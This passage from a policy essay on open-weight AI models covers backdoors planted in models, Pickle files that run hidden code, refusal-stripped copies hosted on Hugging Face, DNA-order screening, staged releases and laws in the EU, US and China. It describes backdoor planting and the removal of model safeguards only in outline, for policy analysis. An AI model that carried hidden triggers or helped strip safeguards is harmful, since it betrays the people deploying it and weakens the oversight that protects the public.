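Testing can't replace this check, because a backdoor like the one ProjectDiscovery hid in a Qwen model does nothing until its trigger appears. Planting it took only a public dataset and a rented graphics chip. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe also planted a lasting backdoor in a model by changing about 0.02% of its parameters. The model file itself can be dangerous too, because developers have often distributed models in Pickle, a format that can run hidden code on the computer that opens the file.

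A signature also doesn't reveal a model's lineage. Cisco's *Models Don’t Have Passports* notes that some of Nvidia's Nemotron models were built from Alibaba's Qwen base weights, which a buyer might not guess from the label. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) explains that investigators who don't know a model's lineage can't tell whether a fault came from the model, its parent or later fine-tuning. If the parent is at fault, every product built on it may have the same problem.

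A company running a model needs input and output filters, limits on access and rate of use, and human supervision. Microsoft and Nvidia recommend these layers partly because a company can update them quickly, whereas retraining and redistributing weights may lag behind new threats. They also advise monitoring outside the company for new variants of the model, changes to the sites that distribute it, new misuse techniques and newly reported vulnerabilities.

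The company should also repeat its safety tests whenever it changes the model. The insurer that fine-tuned a model on its old letters would need to test the model's refusals after fine-tuning, and again after compressing it to run on cheaper machines. The tests should include harmless requests too, since a model that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly safe. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that Nvidia released a free set of testing tools, Model Risk Bench, on 1 December. Nvidia and Microsoft both gain from this work, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Microsoft sells security products. The advice is still sound, but a small firm without security staff may struggle to follow all of it.

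### Three cases that test the distinction

#### A teenager who leaves for a companion app

If a 15-year-old finds a careful chatbot dull and moves to a companion app with no restrictions, the careful chatbot fails to protect that teenager. The argument about switching seems to apply to user safety in this case. There are many alternatives. Child Mags' *How do teens really use AI companions?* mentions hundreds of companion apps, and Common Sense Media gives an "Unacceptable" rating for under-18s to all the popular platforms that Michael Robb listed in a presentation on the subject.

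But the teenager has switched to another app, not downloaded weights, and that app's operator could also check ages and respond to distress if it chose to or had to, whether its model is open or closed. Alternatives can also be safer than the product the teenager left. Common Sense Media found that some mental health apps designed for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of the first explicit disclosure.

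Most teenagers probably don't choose a chatbot for its lack of restrictions. In a 2026 survey cited by Common Sense Media, 40% of American 9- to 17-year-olds named ChatGPT among the chatbots they had used, far more than named any other. A teenager who came to a chatbot for homework help may mention a crisis there, so that product's safeguards matter. A count of where Character.AI's teenage users went after its November 2025 ban would be far better evidence than the survey or the homework example. Strict rules can also push people out for no gain. Researchers who study how young people use these tools write in Child Mags that the ban also ended creative and playful uses.

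#### An employee who commits fraud with the company's assistant

Suppose an accounts clerk asks the company's AI assistant to write a convincing invoice from a supplier that doesn't exist, and then to approve the payment. Writing the invoice is a routine task, so an open model on the clerk's laptop would do it about as well. Approving the payment requires access to the company's accounts, which the model on the laptop doesn't have.

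In an example with invented numbers, nine in ten such clerks would turn to an open model, so w is 0.9. If q is 0.95 for the invoice, a refusal prevents about 15% of the blocked misuse. If q is 0.05 for the payment, a limit on the assistant's access prevents about 95%. The company's logs would also help to catch the clerk.

In this case the user is the threat and the operator is the victim, a combination missing from the table of three kinds. In practice this case works like security, because the victim controls the safeguard and wants it. Safeguards on the tools and data a product can reach still work even if every model is open.

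#### An app that sells fake nude images

Some apps exist to turn photographs of real people into sexual images without their consent. The customer wants the image and the operator earns money by making it, so neither would ask for a safeguard, and the person harmed is outside the transaction. The developer of the underlying image model could cut the app off if the model were closed, but not if it were open. The claim that product safeguards protect nothing is correct for these apps because they have none, so any protection has to come from outside the product.

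### Whether price competition will strip safeguards out

Far more operators want to save money than want to do harm. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and Codex to Chinese open-weight models and that its coding costs fell by 90%. The German software company SAP has replaced some expensive models in its products. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year.

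As the price of the model falls, safeguards become a larger share of total costs. The hypothetical firm with 100,000 customer requests a month could cut its model costs from $20,000 to $2,000 by switching models. If filters and a part-time reviewer cost $4,400 a month, the firm would then spend more than twice as much on safeguards as on the model, and a manager looking for further savings would notice.

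A firm's financial incentive to keep safeguards depends on how much of the damage it would bear when something goes wrong. Suppose a serious incident does $500,000 of damage and the safeguards cut the yearly chance of one from 20% to 5%. They prevent $75,000 of expected damage a year and cost $52,800, so they are worth keeping if the firm bears all the damage. If it bears only a quarter, they save it $18,750, which is less than they cost, so it has a reason to drop them. A leak of the firm's own records falls mostly on the firm, while fraud that a customer commits with its chatbot falls mostly on other people. Price competition should therefore lead firms to cut misuse prevention first and security last.

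There is little evidence on what integrators do. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, writes that many organisations adopting open-weight models for their lower cost, privacy and control are not addressing the risks. Revolut's saving shows that price can lead a large company to switch models, but not that Revolut dropped any safeguards when it switched.

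Liability has already changed products. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors, a central feature of its service, after families sued. Customers can now compare open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, a public ranking that uses risk categories developed by Microsoft and Nvidia. It is unknown whether buyers will pay more for models that rank higher. Insurers that cover data breaches have an obvious reason to ask clients which filters they run, but the prediction that they will do so rests on incentives, not on any record of insurers' behaviour.

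Lawsuits also reach some companies much more easily than others. All 13 complaints that Bernard and Hendrix describe were against OpenAI, which is rich and famous. The obscure maker of a companion app has little money to win and may be hard to find. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes the states' charge as marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed vulnerable users to serious risks. A company that never promises safety gives a state less to sue over, so these suits put more pressure on firms that advertise their safeguards than on firms that have none.

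## Controls outside the product

The maker of an app that fakes nude images won't add safeguards to it, and someone who runs a model at home with its safeguards removed has no provider overseeing their use. Controls on these people have to act outside the product. Websites that host models can refuse to carry some of them, companies that run models for customers can filter and monitor use, and suppliers can check orders for the physical materials that some attacks need. Before release, the developer can also delay or withhold the weights.

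When people download a model, the operator can no longer refuse their requests, see who is asking, ban them, or withdraw the model. Controls outside the product can be judged by which of these abilities they restore, and over how many people.

### Websites that store models

Hugging Face is probably the first place most people would look for a stripped model, so its rules matter more than any other site's. Its content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, as Stokel-Walker reported on 11 November 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary from a site that tracks companies' terms, Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, and it expects uploaders to reduce the risk of misuse before they publish. ConductAtlas adds that the company can act case by case against models that don't clearly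 break any listed rule. As written, the policy would let Hugging Face remove almost any stripped model.

Hugging Face has rarely used this power. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. A month later Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another GLM-5.3 stripped of its safeguards and an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1. Another uploader described a GLM-5.3 copy as built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed that it had produced working ransomware. The company did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

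The word "designed" is part of the difficulty, because removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily make it a hacking tool. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a program that removes them, says this turns a model into "an answering machine" and nothing more. Andrew Arditi, a researcher whose 2024 work helped explain how models refuse, told Stokel-Walker that he felt torn about hosting copies of models with their refusals removed. A ban on all such copies would affect security staff who need a model that doesn't refuse. A rule based on how a model is advertised is easier to defend but also easier to avoid, since an uploader can offer the same weights under a blander name.

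The policy may also fit other harms better. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* emphasises consent and favours settling disputes between users and the people who publish models. That suits a woman who finds a model trained on her face and complains. But no particular person has grounds to complain about a model stripped of its safeguards until somebody has used it.

Even quick removal has limits. Civitai, a site for image models, deleted some of its models, but volunteers put copies on Hugging Face and set up a separate website that directs people to them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip the safeguards from a model themselves, but he sees a large difference between that and giving everyone models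 with the safeguards already removed.

The formula supports his claim. In the earlier example of casual users, copies that were easy to get cut the share of blocked misuse that a product actually prevented, from 91% to 64%. A host that removes such copies therefore makes other companies' product safeguards more effective, at least against people who give up easily.

Hugging Face has much more control over Spaces, a feature that lets people use models on the company's own computers through a web page, because there it could filter requests and answers as any operator can. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, tested nine of the most popular image-editing Spaces in June 2026, using an AI-generated picture of a woman and a request to make her topless. Seven complied. The group then published a decoy tool, which made no images but received 1,081 requests within a week. According to Engadget's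 *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, 73% were sexual, and 6.7% of those, about 50 requests, targeted a minor.

Only 3% of the Spaces that AI Forensics audited checked their output. Paul Bouchaud, who led the research, said that the platform applies no safeguards of its own and that most developers don't add any, according to IBTimes UK's *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes*. Open weights do not explain this failure, because the requests passed through Hugging Face's own machines, where it could have applied the same safeguards as a closed operator.

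### Companies that run models for customers

Few people can run the largest open models on their own machines, so nearly everyone who wants to use one has to pay a host or rent the chips. A host that sells access to a finished service sees every request. It can filter requests, check who its customers are and close accounts, which gives it most of the controls a closed developer has. However, it can withdraw a model only from its own service. Tse and colleagues regard identity checks and monitoring by hosts and downstream companies as the main controls left after a release.

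Hosting companies have rarely offered models with their safeguards removed, but a customer can rent chips and install one himself. The cloud company then knows who is paying and how much computing he uses, but it doesn't normally read what he types. If it did, banks and hospitals would have good reason to take their work elsewhere. Checking customers' identities is more realistic than monitoring what they type. It won't stop a harmful request, but it may help the police afterwards, which could deter some people.

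The protection that comes from a model's size also weakens over time. The price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Epoch AI's estimate for models that fit on a consumer graphics card implies that a host can control access to a given ability for about a year before people can run a model with that ability at home.

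Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, wants to put the control in the chips. A chip with "attestation" can prove to an outsider what software it is running, and it could limit large jobs that nobody has verified. This would restore some monitoring while leaving the weights free to download. It would also let somebody see into a great deal of private computing, and the chips people already own don't have attestation. Gomes acknowledges both problems and thinks the scheme would probably need an international body roughly like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Tse and colleagues call hardware-based methods promising in concept but say nobody has demonstrated them on a frontier-sized model.

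### Licences

Developers can attach conditions to a download. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but someone allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). When people modify a model and upload the result, the new page also often omits the original restrictions, according to research cited by Tse and colleagues.

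A licence can still influence a company that can be found and has assets, because the developer can sue it. An integrator that sells a product openly will probably read the terms, but a fraudster won't. Licences therefore restore a little of the developer's power to ban users, but only over those who were unlikely to misuse the model.

### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who gets biological advice from a model still has to obtain materials, such as synthetic DNA, which laboratories order online. Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* how companies like his, Ansa Biotechnologies, check these orders. They compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it matches one, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

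Suppose a closed product refuses determined users who need made-to-order DNA, and w and q are both 0.9, so the refusal prevents 19% of the misuse. If DNA suppliers stop a share s of the remaining attempts, the share prevented becomes 1 − w × q × (1 − s). If s is 0.8, an invented figure, the share prevented rises from 19% to 84%. The formula leaves out people whom suppliers stop but no chatbot ever refused.

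On 4 June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening of nucleic acid synthesis orders mandatory. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, helped to organise the letter, which appears in its *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories concede that the evidence on how much AI adds to present biological threats is "genuinely mixed", but argue that the case for screening doesn't depend on any view of AI. They also want suppliers to keep records, so that investigators can trace a threat that screening missed because no single order looked suspicious.

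Nathan Lambert, who defends open models, signed the letter, as did Sayash Kapoor, the lead author of the 2024 study of marginal risk. The heads of DNA companies also signed, even though the cost of the rule falls on their industry, which makes it easy for AI companies to support. Gammack gives a commercial reason. A supplier that skips screening can win an order that a careful one turns down, and a rule that binds everyone removes that advantage.

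The United States has repeatedly changed how binding its nucleic acid screening policy is. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, later made screening a condition of federal research funding, and revoked that requirement in mid-2025. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a replacement, 15 months after its own deadline. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, sets out the terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

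| Measure | Whom it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| International Gene Synthesis Consortium's protocol | Member companies that choose to follow it | Voluntary; the group dates from 2009 |
| White House policy NSTM-6 | Anyone who buys synthetic DNA with federal life-science funding | Issued November 2026, in full force from October 2027 |
| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 in Congress | Suppliers generally, including those with no federally funded customers | Not law |
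| British screening law | Laboratories that make DNA | Under consideration in August 2026 |

Under the new policy, recipients of federal money must buy from certified suppliers, who must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory may run only jobs that an approved screening program has authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

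The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals, and somebody planning an attack is unlikely to be using a federal grant. NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. The House bill would go further, but it was introduced on 31 August and is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI hopes for a combined law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill. California's Assembly Bill 1864 would set similar rules within the state, though Gammack would prefer a single national standard.

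Gammack warns that comparing orders with known threats becomes less reliable as AI designs sequences that function like those threats but look unlike anything in nature. Screening will have to improve for s to stay high. It also does nothing about fraud, fake images or hacking, which need no laboratory supplies.

### Delaying or withholding the weights

Controls on an open model are most effective before anyone can download it. Zhipu staged its release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing the risk that people would use the model for attack as well as defence. It first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then opened access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from Tse and colleagues, who include Zhipu staff.

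Zhipu had all the powers of a closed developer until it released the weights. The delay was short. Zhipu's release statement is dated 14 August, and in September Anthropic published tests in which it had removed the model's refusals. The model then complied with every harmful request in one set. A delay of a few weeks helps a browser maker much more than it helps a hospital.

Tse and colleagues' case for lower danger thresholds on open models compares two sides. On one side is the exposure that a release creates:

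- the deployment environment, meaning where and under what supervision people will run the model
- the threat source, meaning who might cause harm with it
- the enabling capability, meaning what a skilled team could get out of the weights, not what the released version agrees to do

Exposure is weighed against societal resilience, which is how well a society can absorb the harm. A release crosses the threshold when exposure exceeds resilience. Opening the weights makes the environment harder to supervise and gives every kind of actor access at once, so the same capability leaves a smaller margin below the threshold. A closed developer can accept a higher level of capability because its filters and account checks reduce the risk.

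The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't establish how much lower the threshold should be. Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgement, and OpenAI described its own decisions the same way when METR asked for clear criteria. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can release a green model fully, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. If a developer realises only after release that a model belongs in the red zone, the only measures left in the framework are responses by others.

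Their framework also contains a second standard that conflicts with the first. It asks for the most intensive checks when an open model exceeds the best closed ones and lighter measures when it is well below them. Like the comparison OpenAI made for gpt-oss, this standard becomes more permissive as frontier models improve. GLM-5.3 is a hard case for the argument that open models deserve a lower threshold. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview to selected partners, and in Anthropic's own tests GLM-5.3 was nearly as good at building browser exploits. If the argument is right, one would expect Zhipu to have been more cautious than Anthropic, but it published the weights a few months later.

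Özcan and colleagues propose a similar scheme of tiers in which developers have to demonstrate safety before opening a model further. They note that a voluntary version is weak because one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to open. Thresholds protect people only if every capable developer keeps to them, which is the main reason for wanting a law.

### What the law requires

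#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to open and closed models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Tse and colleagues explain that the provider of such a model must evaluate it, test it by attacking it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, even under an open licence. The drafters of the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, accepted that developers can hardly monitor misuse of open weights. Özcan and colleagues note that the drafters instead encourage safeguards before release and clear documentation for the companies that build on a model.

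A company that modifies a model becomes its legal provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Gomes sees a gap in this rule, because the European Commission's guidelines exempt minor modifications. Removing a model's refusals is the change that matters most for misuse, but it takes so little computing power that it counts as minor. A firm that retrains a model heavily to read medical scans could take on new duties, while a person who strips its refusals in an afternoon probably would not. A lawyer might argue that removing refusals does change the systemic risk, but someone would still have to identify the person, and many uploaders use only a username.

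The law has more effect on companies that put a modified model into a product. Gomes notes that they can be liable for harm under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which gives them a reason to replace the lost safeguards. Makers of fake-nude apps have no interest in replacing them, and the EU and the UK are moving to ban those apps outright.

#### The United States

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to their models but did not require approval. The Next Web reported in August that the resulting framework reviewed certain closed models for hacking risk but did not cover open ones. It is difficult to establish whether that has changed. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework.

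Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that in June the US government used export controls to block Anthropic's closed models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after hearing that someone had got past Fable's safeguards against hacking. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lawfare wrote in October that Anthropic's models returned on 1 July. For a few weeks, the government was stricter with American models that had safeguards than with Chinese models whose safeguards anyone could remove.

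After Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the break-in on its servers, David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models "handle without issue". This policy advice rests on the argument against product safeguards, and it is reasonable for tasks where q is close to 1 and the users are determined or are defenders. But it assumes that everyone whom an American product refuses will turn to a Chinese model, and the evidence suggests that many don't.

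In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI backed different versions of a Massachusetts bill on frontier safety, according to Axios. The version Anthropic supported required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue. The version OpenAI endorsed had none of these provisions. Repeated testing suits closed models better than open ones, because a developer that finds a new danger in a closed model can restrict the product, while testing an open model could only warn people.

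#### China

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so China's rules could affect open weights more than anyone else's. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that they mainly address content, intellectual property and users' rights. Graham Webster of Stanford told The Next Web that Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. Official guidance now comes a little closer to addressing the problem. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has called on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses and tell people about the risks of downloaded models. This advice concerns documents and terms of use, which people who intend harm can ignore.

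On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the ministry issues the final list.

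### What companies and legislators want

The July 2026 industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, has the broadest support of the competing positions. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signing companies. They argue that closed models are not inherently safe, since people can breach or misuse them and outsiders can't detect some failures. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that open weights let a wide community find weaknesses and develop safeguards.

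The letter's signatories are right about closed models, as the jailbreaks and benchmark results show. Their argument about open models is weaker, because a community that finds a flaw can't make anyone install the repair. The letter would restore none of the lost powers, and the signatories don't claim that it would. They want governments not to restrict open weights early, and many have a commercial interest in this because they sell chips, as Nvidia does, or build products on open models. OpenAI first abstained and then signed, although it also warns officials about the risks of powerful open models and wants a national framework that it has not described in detail.

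The signatories also defended distillation as a common technique that policymakers should not confuse with theft. According to Axios, advocates of open models worry that a law against distillation could restrict models that developers built independently.

#### Amodei's three measures

Anthropic did not sign. In its reply, published on 27 July, Amodei gave a practical reason against banning open weights. American businesses barred from using Chinese models would lose a cheap supplier, but "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He proposed three other measures.

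The first is to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against smuggling. Amodei's main concern is military competition between states, and he expects these controls to help against misuse only indirectly. They would restore none of the four powers, but if they worked, they would slow Chinese developers and lengthen the capability gap, which gives defenders more time. How well they work is disputed. Gomes points out that DeepSeek built R1 under export restrictions, and that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months.

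The second control, action against large-scale distillation, would also work by widening the gap. If Chinese models are within a few months of the frontier because their developers train them on American models' answers, stopping this would lengthen the delay. Developers would still catch up, since rivals also work out each other's advances independently. The accusations of distillation against particular companies remain disputed.

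The third measure is mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. It comes closest to replacing the control a developer loses once people download a model. Developers can't withdraw open weights, but testing can give a government one chance to block their release. The tests would have to include hostile retraining of the kind OpenAI did on gpt-oss. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. Testing would not affect models already in circulation.

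#### The charge of self-interest

Critics see these proposals as protection for closed developers. Sacks has accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Others warn of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules that keep competitors out. Closed developers would clearly gain from strict rules on open models. Amodei concedes that a ban would shield companies like his but says this was never his goal.

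A rule isn't wrong just because its supporters would benefit from it, and looking at whom it would burden helps separate the two questions. The Massachusetts bill that Anthropic supported would also apply to Anthropic, at some cost and legal risk. Mandatory testing would cost Anthropic relatively little because it already tests its models, while a new competitor would have to set up the whole process. A lower danger threshold for open models would burden only companies that publish weights. The critics' case is therefore strongest against the lower threshold, which also has the clearest safety reason behind it. Having a public body set the thresholds and run the tests would answer part of the objection, because no competitor would decide what counts as dangerous.

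#### Barring Chinese models from government work

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees recommended keeping Chinese open-weight models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models instead. They warned that removing the Chinese models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

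This measure could reduce the risk that a hidden backdoor leaks an agency's data, or that the country comes to depend on a foreign supplier. It would not restore any power over misuse, because criminals can use the models without a federal contract. American open models would carry the same risk of misuse as Chinese ones, so switching to them would not restore the four powers either. Researchers would feel the effects of a broader ban sooner than criminals would. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

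### Weights published abroad

A national rule binds only the developers, hosts and companies that the government can reach. If the United States required tests before release and a laboratory elsewhere published an untested model, Americans could still download it. Hugging Face could refuse to host it, but other sites, such as ModelScope in China, could carry it, and people can share copies directly. This is why Amodei says testing has to be global and the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation is possible on biological weapons, because an epidemic would threaten China too.

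Gomes goes further and argues that one-sided restrictions can make matters worse. When governments close off supervised access and offer nothing in its place, he expects people to move to foreign providers, smuggled chips and private copies, where nobody can see what they do. He cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited. Those employees mostly wanted to get their work done, so the survey is better evidence about ordinary users than about people planning harm. Ordinary use still matters to his case because only 30 countries host public cloud services with the chips that AI needs, and for much of the rest of the world a downloaded model is the main alternative to sending data abroad.

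Physical supplies are easier than model weights to control across borders. A DNA company has to ship its product, and it may accept American rules for all its orders so that it can sell to American customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that access to the American market could spread screening worldwide without a treaty. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports that British officials can achieve little unless other major centres of DNA production act too. Weights need no shipping and most are free, so no country has similar leverage over a foreign developer that gives them away. Governments have the most direct power over open weights when the developers work in their countries, but China's draft export rules, which would apply to the developers of most of the leading models,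 make their main exceptions for open-source releases.
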